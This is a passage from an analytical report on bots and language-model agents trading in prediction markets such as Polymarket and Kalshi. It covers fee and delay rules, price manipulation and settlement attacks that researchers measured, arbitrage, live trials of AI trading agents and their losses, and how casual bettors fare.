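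Suppose Bitcoin rises and a contract becomes worth 52 cents while someone is still offering it at 50. Without a fee, a bot could buy it, sell it at 52 and keep 2 cents. With the January fee, it would pay about 1.56 cents on each trade and lose 1.1 cents. It could still make a small average profit by holding the contract until settlement, or by posting its own offer to sell and waiting for a buyer, which carries no fee. Larger price moves would remain profitable either way, so the fee removes the smallest opportunities but bots can still race for the rest. No study has compared bots' activity before and after the fee, but bots still did most of the taking in these contracts in February and March.

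The fee also became a source of income for Polymarket. At first, Polymarket passed the money on to makers, according to Cointelegraph's *Polymarket quietly introduces taker fees on 15-minute crypto markets*. But Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, an analysis for the data company Dune, calculates that makers received only 20% to 25% of the $23.7 million in fees that Polymarket had collected across the site by the end of March. Polymarket now earns more when takers, including bots, trade more, so it has a financial reason not to drive fast bots away entirely.

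Since 20 November, Polymarket has charged a fee rate of 1% or 5% in every category except geopolitics, which remains free. If the formula is unchanged, the fee on a crypto contract is now at most 1.25 cents. Takers in the highest tier get 60% of their fees back, so the fee deters them less than it deters others.

### Delays on takers' orders

Polymarket also has a speed bump, a delay on takers' orders that gives makers time to cancel stale quotes. For a long time, the delay on crypto contracts was reportedly half a second. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*, a repost of an article from the news site Protos, says traders noticed that this delay had suddenly disappeared. The article is undated, but it mentions the five-minute contracts, so it must have appeared after their launch. It relies on traders' posts, and Polymarket's changelog mentions neither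 the half-second delay nor its removal.

One trader quoted in the article said that the delay had been "basically free money" for makers. The delay was half a second, which is a long time for a crypto bot. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the gap between the two trades that bots on the exchange Binance made in one kind of arbitrage (buying something and selling it elsewhere or in another form at a higher price). For one version of this arbitrage, the most common gap fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. A maker that reacts this fast can easily cancel its order within half a second, but without a delay it has to beat every taker.

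By June, takers faced a delay of 250 milliseconds but could cancel their orders while they waited, which gave them a free option. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, a maker offers it at 50, and its value is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 cents during the delay. If the maker is too slow to change its offer, a taker that can't cancel breaks even on average, before fees. A taker that can cancel will trade only after a rise, so it gains 2 cents half the time and nothing otherwise, at the maker's expense.

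*Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that Polymarket closed this loophole from 5 June. Once an order entered the delay, the trader could not cancel it, even by disconnecting, and the exchange set aside the money to pay for it. The report cites an announcement by Polymarket's developer account on X. The changelog does not list this change, but its 17 August entry confirms that the delay had been 250 milliseconds.

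That entry records a cut in the delay to 50 milliseconds. Polymarket raised it to 150 milliseconds 18 days later. The changelog gives no reason for either change. Nobody has published measurements of how any of these delays affected spreads or makers' losses, so there is no evidence on which length works best.

Other exchanges have used much longer delays. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com holds customers' sports bets for three seconds but exempts market makers. The delay protects market makers from customers who see a goal before they do. It also slows customers who have no such advantage, and it doesn't stop one exempt firm from taking another's stale quote.

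### Settlement on an average price

The August change targeted traders who moved Bitcoin's price in the last seconds of a contract to change its result. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study of this practice on 30 June, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the new rule on 30 July. Under the old rule, raising Bitcoin's price by $60 at the close raised the settlement price by about $60. Under the new rule, keeping the price $60 higher for the last ten seconds of a 60-second average raises the settlement price by only $10.

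Dai and colleagues then compared the 79 days before the switch with the first 79 days under the 60-second average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra net trading on Binance in the final ten seconds, compared with the months before these contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| How often a large late push beat a side with at least a 90% chance of winning | 27% | 2.5% |
| Profits in manipulated periods of 921 accounts classed as manipulators before the switch | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

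The fall in profits probably overstates the effect, because the researchers picked accounts that had made money before the switch. Some had just been lucky, and a manipulator could have moved to a new account. The figures on pushes don't have this problem. After the switch, the side that a late push favoured won no more often than it did in periods without one. Publicity may also have discouraged some manipulators, but it would not explain why the pushes that still happened no longer worked.

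A push of a given size is also less likely to change the result of a longer contract, because Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price. Dai and colleagues found only 7% more late trading on Binance with 15-minute contracts that settled on a single price, compared with 50% more after the five-minute contracts opened.

Speed still matters when a contract settles on an average price. In *"TWAP Fixes Latency" Is a Half-Truth That Will Cost Bot Traders Money*, the pseudonymous trader casatrick (2026) argues that bots still race to take stale quotes during the contract and to work out where the average is heading. The article is an opinion piece with no trading data, but arithmetic supports the second point. Suppose that over the first 40 seconds of a 60-second averaging period, Bitcoin averages $20 above the price it has to beat. The contract will then pay unless Bitcoin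 averages at least $40 below that price over the last 20 seconds. A bot that works this out from the latest prices can buy from makers that have not yet worked it out.

### How much of the trading bots do

Armani classified takers by their activity to estimate how much of the volume in Polymarket's "up or down" crypto contracts came from bots between 15 February and 15 March 2026. A heavy bot was an address that made at least 10,000 trades and was active on at least 20 days and in at least 20 different hours of the day. An active bot made at least 1,000 trades and traded on at least 10 days. Armani then added the two groups' shares of the volume for each contract length.

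| Length of contract | Bots' share of volume | Share of casual and regular traders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% | 4–5% |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 4–5% |
| 1 hour | 45% | at least 26% |
| 4 hours or longer | 31% | 41% |

In the five-minute contracts, 6,189 bot addresses made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual addresses made 166,000, or about four each. The average bot address traded about 310 times a day, roughly once per five-minute period. In the five- and 15-minute contracts, bots placed bets of $6 to $7, compared with $15 to $25 for casual traders.

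The bot shares are rough estimates. Accounts classified as bots made 55% of the volume in five-minute contracts, and "frequent traders" with at least 100 trades made another 40%. Some of these frequent traders were probably bots that fell short of the thresholds, and if all of them were, the bots' share would be 95%. An owner can also keep a bot below the thresholds by spreading its trades over many addresses. Some people could also be counted as bots, because some apps let a person place a bet with one tap, and a keen user could make 1,000 trades in a month.

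The method may explain part of the difference between short and long contracts. A bot that trades only weekly contracts has far fewer occasions to trade and may never reach 1,000 trades, so the method is more likely to miss it. Armani suggests that bots had a larger share of 15-minute contracts than of five-minute ones because they had more time to adapt to the 15-minute contracts. This is plausible, since Polymarket's changelog shows that the five-minute contracts launched only three days before the measurement began, not five weeks, the figure given in the analysis.

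Armani also measured volume by the number of contracts, so a contract bought for 5 cents counts as much as one bought for 95. The classification leaves out makers, many of whom are almost certainly bots. Dai and colleagues found 227 accounts that behaved like market makers in the five-minute contracts. Each averaged at least 50 trades per contract it traded, or at least one every six seconds.

A language-model agent could count as either a bot or a frequent trader. One that made a decision every 15 minutes, as the fastest of Zhang and colleagues' agents did, would make about 2,800 decisions in this period. It would count as a bot if it traded in a little over a third of them and as a frequent trader if it traded less. The bot shares therefore don't show how many traders use language models.

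### Arbitrage between related contracts

Bots also race to exploit inconsistent prices. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 52, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Prices can also be inconsistent across markets. A basketball team that wins by more than five points must also win the game, so a contract on that margin should never cost more than one on the win. If it does, a trader can buy the win and bet against the margin for a combined price of less than $1, and at least one of the contracts will pay $1.

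*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues) estimates that traders made about $40 million from both kinds of arbitrage in Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. The period included the US presidential election, when trading was unusually heavy. The trades were sometimes riskier than the arithmetic suggests, because traders had to buy two contracts separately and the second price might change after the first purchase.

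More recent data from basketball suggest that little profit remains for traders who are not very fast. For *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) collected 75 million order-book snapshots for 173 games in February and March 2026.

| | Within one market | Between the winner and the winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities found | 7 | 290 |
| Median duration during play | 3.6 seconds | 16 seconds |
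| Typical return | 11% | 1% |

In about three quarters of the cases in the last column, only about 15 contracts were available on average. A 1% return on 15 pairs that cost almost $1 each is about 15 cents. Polymarket has since introduced fees on these markets as well. At the 5% sports rate that it set in July, a pair with prices near 95 and 4 cents costs about 0.4 cents in fees, which would take nearly half of a 1-cent profit. If both prices were near 50 cents, the fees would be about 2.5 cents and the trade would lose money.

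Cheng and colleagues could check each order book only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they would have missed most opportunities that bots closed within a second. Their results could reflect either a market with few pricing mistakes or one in which fast bots correct many mistakes almost at once. The results do not contradict the $40 million estimate, which covers a whole year and every kind of event. The studies also measured different things: Saguillo and colleagues counted profits that traders had already made, while Cheng and colleagues counted prices still available.

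### Backing out of losing trades

Some traders found a way to win by making their own losing trades fail, without being faster or better informed. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and reports the trade to both sides immediately, but the trade becomes final only when the exchange records it on a public blockchain shortly afterwards. In a five-minute contract, the result can become clear during that gap. A trader who can still back out keeps the winning bets and cancels the losing ones, much like the takers who could cancel during the 250-millisecond delay.

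*The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined every failed settlement from August 2025 to August 2026 and attributed 994,196 of the 2,037,304 failures (49%) to deliberate attacks. Most of the others had ordinary causes, such as an account that had run out of money. One suspicious account won 286 of the 287 bets that went through.

The attackers would have lost an estimated $103.7 million if the cancelled trades had gone through. This figure measures avoided losses, not profit. Their counterparties would not have won that much in an honest market either, because many of these orders made sense only because the trader could cancel them. Shen and colleagues did not estimate each account's profit because the gains often went to other accounts that they could not link to the attacker.

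The attacks changed as Polymarket improved its defences, and the researchers counted 37 variants. An upgrade on 28 April blocked one method, but attackers switched to others. There were 862,423 failures in the following week, nearly as many as in the previous nine months. In the worst hour, on 4 May, 24% of settlements failed. A second upgrade that day restricted what traders could do with their money before settlement. The daily failure rate fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days and averaged 0.04% after that. Blocking individual accounts would have achieved much less, since the attacks came from more than 47,000 addresses and two thirds of them appeared only once.

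The attack count is probably a reliable minimum. Shen and colleagues checked 1,527 randomly chosen cases by hand and found no mistakes. But they checked only failures already classed as attacks, so the check could not measure how many attacks they missed. They also wrote their own rules for recognising an attack, because no independent list of attacks existed.

Failed trades are especially dangerous for automated traders that act on every reported trade. Suppose an agent buys one half of an arbitrage pair, sees a report that the trade succeeded and buys the other half. If the first trade then fails, the agent is left with an unhedged bet it never meant to make. Shen and colleagues describe attackers who lured arbitrage bots into this position and then bought their unwanted contracts cheaply. An agent can protect itself by waiting until the first trade is final, but it may then miss the price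 it wanted for the other half.

### Where language models could help

None of these studies identifies a trader that used a language model. Agents that decide every few minutes are too slow to compete for stale quotes, and even one that answered in five seconds would take more than 30 times as long as Polymarket's current taker delay. The five-second agent might catch some of the basketball opportunities that lasted 16 seconds, but it would have to spend less than 15 cents on the model to profit from most of them.

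The best evidence that language models can be useful here comes from the search for related contracts. On a day with 8,759 new markets, which Dubach found to be typical for the first half of 2026, there are more than 38 million possible pairs. Saguillo and colleagues first selected markets with similar topics and end dates. A language model then read the descriptions and worked out which combinations of results were possible. The model needs to do this only once per pair, and then an ordinary bot can watch the two prices and trade within milliseconds. The study showed that this method can find links, but it used past data and involved no trading, so it did not test whether the method can beat other traders to them.

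Arbitrage becomes risky when a trader misreads the contract. Saguillo and colleagues mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which ended with two winners although the market's rules allowed only one. Anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning of "winner" could have lost money. An agent that reads the settlement rules carefully might avoid such mistakes, but copies of the same model could also misread the rules in the same way.

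Language models may matter more as programmers than as traders. Each rule change made some existing bots obsolete. The April upgrade stopped older trading software from working and deleted all waiting orders, and the August switch changed the price used to settle contracts. An owner whose model can rewrite and test a bot within hours would have an advantage over slower rivals. Cheaper programming could also bring in more bots, leaving less profit for each. Both effects are conjecture, because trading records don't show who or what wrote a bot or any of the 37 variants of the attack on settlement.

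Language models could also help with contracts on politics or sport, where news often arrives as text that a simple program can't interpret. A model could read a court ruling or an injury report and decide which contracts it affects. If the time of an announcement is known, the model could write down in advance what each possible result would mean, and a fast bot could then act on the actual result. No study has yet measured whether traders who do this react sooner or earn more.

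Slow agents also pay the fees that Polymarket introduced to deter fast bots. For the agent that puts an event at 60% and buys at 52 cents, a 5% fee rate reduces the expected profit from 8 cents to about 6.8. If the agent's estimate is only 1 point above the price, the fee of about 1.2 cents exceeds the expected profit. In categories with this rate, an agent that only takes offers therefore has to find larger pricing errors than it did when trading was free.

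## Language-model agents trading with real money

General-purpose agents have mostly lost money in live markets. The best-documented trial in betting is Prediction Arena, which Zhang and colleagues ran from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six models lost heavily on Kalshi but only about 1% on Polymarket. Contests in crypto and shares have had a few winners, but were too short to separate skill from luck.

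### Prediction Arena

| Model | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Trades on Kalshi | Share of settled Kalshi bets won | Return on Polymarket, 28 days | Trades on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 31% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 52% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41% | −2.7% | 86 |
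| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 29% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15% | 0% | 0 |

On Kalshi, every model chose from the same 29 series of contracts. Weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets, so the trial mostly tested whether the models could predict temperatures and snowfall better than other traders.

Zhang and colleagues use the share of settled bets won as their main measure of accuracy, but that share also depends on the prices the agent paid. An agent that buys contracts at 10 cents breaks even by winning one in ten. On Polymarket, GLM-4.7 won about one settled bet in ten and lost almost no money.

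Trading costs probably explain much of the loss on Kalshi. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they paid to enter and again to exit. Kalshi's taker fee follows the same formula as Polymarket's, with a rate of 7% according to *PredictionMarketBench*, so it is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. An agent that buys such a contract and sells it at unchanged quotes pays the fee twice and also loses the spread, often 2 to 5 cents. The total is 5.5 to 8.5 cents, or 11% to 17% of the stake. A model whose forecasts were as good as the market's could lose a lot of money this way. But costs don't explain all the losses, because Grok 4.1 Fast traded least and lost most. It placed a few large weather bets, and most were wrong.

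Only Grok 4.20 was ever well ahead. It had gained 15.5% by 6 February, then lost 9% in a few hours on 11 February when several related bets settled against it together. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it did not cap the total across related bets. Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst day on the same date, losing 2.6%. The two losses could reflect a shared mistake, but one day is weak evidence of that.

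### Why the Polymarket losses were smaller

Zhang and colleagues compare an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket with one of 22.6% on Kalshi, and say both cover 9 February to 9 March. The Kalshi figure looks too high for those four weeks. The average Kalshi account had already lost 13.8% of its opening balance by 14 February, and it lost about 12% of the remainder by 9 March. A fairer comparison is roughly 12% in just over three weeks on Kalshi against 1.1% in four weeks on Polymarket, and the gap is still large.

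The agents traded less on Polymarket than on Kalshi and lost less per trade. Together they made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket and 51 on Kalshi. If each Polymarket account also started with $10,000, the average loss per trade was $1.42, compared with $4.93 on Kalshi. One of the six models never traded on Polymarket, and without it the average loss there rises to 1.4%.

The set-ups differed in ways that could produce this result. On Polymarket, agents could search the whole exchange and skip any market they had no view on. They also had tools for recording beliefs and plans. Polymarket charged no taker fees on most categories until March, whereas Kalshi's fees applied throughout. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents chose better markets or simply found more favourable prices.

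### Why more research did not help

A model's returns had no clear relationship with the number of web searches it made, the amount of text it processed or the time it took. Claude Opus 4.5 used the most computing and finished fourth. Extra research probably didn't raise returns because other traders had read the same public pages, so prices already reflected the information in them. *TraderBench* (2026), a test of 12 models, similarly found that longer reasoning made models better at retrieving information but had no effect on their trading results.

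However, six models are too few to rule out a benefit. With six, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to stand out from chance, and these models differed in much more than how long they spent on research. Giving copies of one model different amounts of research time would be a better test.

### Three days of paper trading

Four newer models joined Prediction Arena on 6 March and traded with imaginary money for the last three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket, the best return in the study, but made no trades on Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% on Polymarket and 0.1% on Kalshi. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi on five trades, and GLM-5 lost 4.1% there on twelve trades.

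These figures are no basis for judging the newer models. They cover only three days, and the software filled every simulated order, whereas many real orders failed.

### Turning forecasts into bets

*PredictionMarketBench* avoids the risk of real trading by replaying recorded order books. Its first release covers four Kalshi events from January 2026: a Bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two American football results. Each trader started each event with $1,000.

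| Trader | Contracts traded | Total profit | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Random trades | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Fixed price rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

Per contract, the language model did little better than random trading, but it lost far more in total because it traded 25 times as much. The fixed rule bought when a price fell well below its recent average and sold when it rose well above. It mostly left offers in the book for others to accept, for which the fee is a quarter of that for accepting an existing offer. But $64 of its $67 profit came from the Bitcoin event, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The language model, GPT-4.1 nano, is small and old, so its result doesn't indicate what current models can do.

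An agent with useful forecasts still has to decide how much to bet on them. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 58 bets that their Raven-Agent had considered on Polymarket and recalculated the results under different staking rules, keeping the forecasts and prices the same.

| Staking rule | Bets | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract the model considered underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
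| Same bets, with more money where the model disagreed more with the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on each bet that passed a set of risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with stakes set by a formula | 42 | +15.9% |

When the model in the second row disagreed most with the market, the model was usually wrong. Its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.329 overall, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

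The risk checks rejected bets that relied on old data, had too little money waiting in the market or added too much to one event. The formula then staked a quarter of what the Kelly criterion recommends, a rule that maximises the long-run growth of an account when the probabilities are correct:

stake = ¼ · (p − q) / (1 − q) · account

Here p is the agent's estimate and q is the price. An agent with $10,000 that gives an event a 60% chance and can buy at 52 cents would stake about $417, well below the $1,500 that Prediction Arena allowed.

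A profit of $131 from 42 bets could easily be luck, and some of those bets had not settled when Wang and colleagues valued them. Raven-Agent's live account had gained $53.92 from 20 predictions. The comparison between rules is more convincing than the profit, because it shows that the same forecasts can produce very different results.

### Contests in crypto and shares

In Alpha Arena, the best-known live contest among language models, the company nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The models could borrow to make larger bets and made a decision every three minutes, according to *Zero alpha* by magnusross.

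| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, slightly more than the 59% these balances imply.

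The ranking depended heavily on when the contest ended. DeepSeek's account was above $23,000 on 27 October, according to AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025), but a week later it had lost more than half of that. Some models also misread their own earlier output or abandoned their exit plans.

A later Alpha Arena season used US technology shares and lasted two weeks. Only Grok 4.20 made a profit, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). A test version of the same model then led Prediction Arena for the first five weeks but finished 20% down.

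*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in LiveTradeBench, another live test, GPT-4.1 earned the best return in shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets because it overreacted. The survey also covers Agent Market Arena, where the design of the agent, such as how it used memory and handled risk, affected profit more than the choice of model, so a ranking that names only the model leaves out much of what determined the result.

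### How much is luck

Most of these contests ran each model once, which is rarely enough to detect skill. If an agent keeps paying 50 cents for contracts worth 54, it needs about 620 unrelated bets before its expected profit is twice the typical random variation. The variation is large because each contract pays either $1 or nothing, so a single result is about 50 cents away from the average. In Prediction Arena, the six models settled 700 positions in total on Kalshi, and many were related.

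Timing alone can turn a trading agent's loss into a gain. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise identical set-ups whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, the first lost $88 and the second gained $21.

Gains from a rising market can also be mistaken for skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models on past share prices and news, with precautions to stop them using knowledge of what happened next. Some beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but a simple trend-following rule earned more than any of them. The agents earned as much without news headlines as with them. As the title implies, their returns came from holding shares while the market rose (beta), not from choosing better ones (alpha).

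### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have since replaced the ones that made the early losses, but the evidence from later in 2026 doesn't yet show that better models trade profitably.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking gain, from a paper-trading account in shares that ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice. The account rose 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Because of the fallback rules, this gain is not evidence of the models' skill.

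Barton and colleagues studied several hundred agents that users had created to trade crypto derivatives between June and August 2026, mostly with imaginary money. In one week in August, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. However, the simulation made the agents' results look better than they would have been in a real market, because their orders never moved the price against them.

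The same researchers gave 416 recorded market situations from their agents' trading to three advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. The quality of the decisions did not measurably differ, although Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run and Qwen3.7-plus cost $8. The situations covered only seven days, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

Forecasting has improved more clearly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters came within 0.26 points per question of ten professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by 20 points. Prediction Arena is worth repeating with current models, because their forecasts may now be good enough to change the result. Matching professionals would still not guarantee a profit, since an agent has to beat the market price by more than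 its trading costs.

### A live market where only agents traded

Contests such as Prediction Arena and Alpha Arena provide little evidence of how agents affect each other, because the agents traded mainly against the rest of the market. In Alpha Arena, for example, accounts of $10,000 were far too small to move the prices of major cryptocurrencies. Replays rule out interaction, because recorded traders can't respond.

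*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a real-money trial that put agents in a market of their own for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 agents, which traded 12 newly launched memecoins (crypto tokens whose value depends mostly on popularity). Users could set a strategy and adjust sliders for risk and activity, but only the agents could place ordinary trades. The agents traded against automated pricing formulas, not an order book, and every trade cost 2.3% in fees. They all used the same Qwen model and could not message each other.

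On the third day, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. Each purchase raised the price and volume that the other agents saw next, which gave them more reason to buy. The researchers also counted 3,878 waves of selling, in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest wave had 438 sales, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

The herding was incomplete, as about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction. All the agents used the same model, so these differences came from their owners' instructions and their existing holdings. The trial had no comparison group using a different model, so it can't show how much of the herding came from sharing a model and how much from watching the same prices.

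Barton and colleagues report in their later paper that the typical account ended with 49% of its stake and that 16% of accounts made a profit. Owners nevertheless withdrew 92% of all the cryptocurrency they had deposited. This could be because larger accounts did better than the typical one or because much of the money was never traded.

The information shown to agents can also push them into the same trades. In the researchers' second system, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not listed. A thin betting market that appeared on such a list could attract many agents at once, even if they used different models.

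### What records would show

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, found that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. It also concluded that none of the studies it reviewed recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision:

- the information the agent received, and when
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between each order and its purpose
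- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or intervention

Alpha Arena recorded the first three. DX Terminal Pro seems to have come closer than any study in the survey. It recorded each prompt, response, order and result, used one fixed model, and logged changes to the owners' instructions. Outsiders can check the trades and instructions on a public blockchain, but the prompts and reasoning are in the company's own logs.

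In one test that the survey describes, leading models given identical inputs repeated their decision only 50% to 96% of the time, so rerunning a decision cannot replace good records.

To study strategy, researchers would also need to know which orders came from which agent, including failed and cancelled orders. They could then check whether an agent changed its behaviour in response to a rival or whether both were reacting to the same news. Live contests that settle on a public blockchain already provide part of this record. According to the survey, nobody has yet used that record to measure how closely the agents' trades move together.

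### Agents for ordinary investors

Companies now offer automated trading on betting markets to people who can't program. In September 2026, the US investing app Public announced a link with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A customer describes a strategy in ordinary words, such as buying or selling an investment when the odds of an interest-rate cut change. Public's AI turns the description into a visual plan, which runs as fixed code once the customer approves it.

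Public calls these products agents, but this report classes them as bots because they follow fixed rules. A fixed rule is predictable, but it doesn't take into account why a price moved. If someone pushes the odds in a thin market, a bot that trades on those odds will respond as it would to real news. Customers can also use Kalshi's prices as a signal for trading other investments, so a false price there could affect their share portfolios.

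The results from DX Terminal Pro offer some evidence that precise instructions help. Owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues did not assign instructions at random, so the owners who wrote precise ones may simply have been better traders.

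## What happens to the people who remain

Most people who bet on Polymarket and Kalshi lose money, and a few accounts collect most of the profits. Some of these accounts belong to trading firms and many are bots, but the records don't show whether a language model made any of the decisions. The evidence below therefore concerns professional and automated traders in general.

### Paying too much for unlikely outcomes

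Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and its event has a 3% chance of happening. The contract is worth 3 cents on average, so the buyer can expect to lose 2 cents, or 40% of the stake. The trader on the other side pays 95 cents for a No contract worth 97 and can expect to gain about 2%. That return mainly attracts traders who can repeat the trade in many markets, as a bot can.

Bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) often return less than bets on likely ones (favourites). Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, and they described it in betting decades before bots existed. Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even, while expensive ones earned small profits.

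On Polymarket, the size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on the averaging method. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) compares the prices of 561 million purchases with what each contract paid.

| What counts equally in the average | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every market | −6.3% | +0.3% |
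| Every event | +4.1% | positive |

The sign changes because one event can contain many markets, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose longshots gain 10% in nine events with one market each and lose 20% in a tenth event with 11 markets. The average is then −6.5% per market but +7% per event. On Polymarket, longshots did worst in events with many markets and in those that attracted the most money. The 19.3% loss is uncertain because its margin of error includes zero. Longshots in sport made money both per dollar and per market.

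The study also casts doubt on the idea that bots' profits come from a fixed group of reckless gamblers. The 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, but their returns were about the same as other buyers'. Experienced accounts and buyers who posted their own offers also lost money on longshots.

Some longshot buyers may know more than the professionals. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a campaign group, examined longshot bets on military and defence markets, counting those of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. At fair prices, no more than 35% of these bets should win, but 52% did. The group suspects insider trading. The losers in these markets were the traders who sold to the longshot buyers.

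### Late purchases and old offers

Casual bettors can be right more often than bots and still lose. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher, found this pattern on Polymarket, according to Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis from April 2026. Someone who pays 92 cents for a 90% chance is right nine times out of ten and loses 2 cents on average. A bot that pays 50 cents for a 53% chance is wrong almost half the time and gains 3 cents. About 70% of the bots' advantage in Della Vedova's study came from better timing, and the rest from earning the spread and placing orders well, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*

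Trading costs add to the loss. If a contract is worth 50 cents and the best offer is 52, a taker who also pays a 1.25-cent fee is immediately down 3.25 cents, or 6% of the money spent. Dubach found that longshots cost proportionally more to trade because their spreads are wide relative to their low prices.

Bettors can avoid the spread by leaving an offer in the book, but the offer can go stale. Someone who bids 48 cents for a team to win and goes to bed may wake up owning a contract worth 35 cents, because the team's best player was injured overnight and a bot that had already read the news sold to them at the old price.

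Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that successful Polymarket accounts mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. Casual bettors wouldn't necessarily profit by posting more offers, because professional market makers can cancel their offers when news arrives.

In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) studied this division using 738,393 trades in 275 of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets over about 24 hours. They sorted 15,134 accounts into makers and retail traders by how they quoted. Makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. The regular makers earned more than 90% of their profit at settlement, and little from buying and reselling at a spread. They mostly bought the side that other traders had underpriced and held it until settlement.

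These figures cover one day of one kind of contract, so luck may have affected them. "Retail" is also a misleading label, because bots place most of the taker orders in five-minute contracts, and much of the $66,700 may have come from bots that lost to better bots.

### Copying apparent winners

Polymarket's trading record is public, so anyone can find an account with a good history and copy its trades. But the copier buys second, and *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) shows that when a formula sets the price, a copier always gets a worse price than the trader it follows.

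The LMSR has the same effect. With b = 100, a trader pays $22.31 to raise the price from 50% to 60%. A copier who then buys the same number of contracts pays $26.24 and pushes the price to 69%. If the true probability is 60%, the first trader can expect to gain $2.01 and the copier to lose $1.91. The first trader could also sell straight after the copier buys, for $26.24, and make a guaranteed profit of $3.92. Anyone with loyal followers therefore has a reason to make trades just for them to copy.

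In an order book, a copier is likely, but not certain, to get a worse price than the trader it copies, because makers may post new offers before it arrives. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, tested this with real money in October 2026. Their bot spent about $1 on each copied trade, and bought only within five minutes of the original trade and at no more than 5 cents above its price. Of its 20 purchases, 13 were at a higher price than the original, five at about the same price and two at a lower one.

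The bot lost $3.04 of the $20.36 it spent. Worse prices accounted for only about 20 cents of that, an average of 0.6 cents a contract over 20 purchases. Most of the loss came from copying bets that lost, and 20 bets are too few to show whether the strategy works. A paper-trading version made 283 purchases and gained about $44, but it would have lost about $12 without a single bet on the cryptocurrency ether that earned $56.

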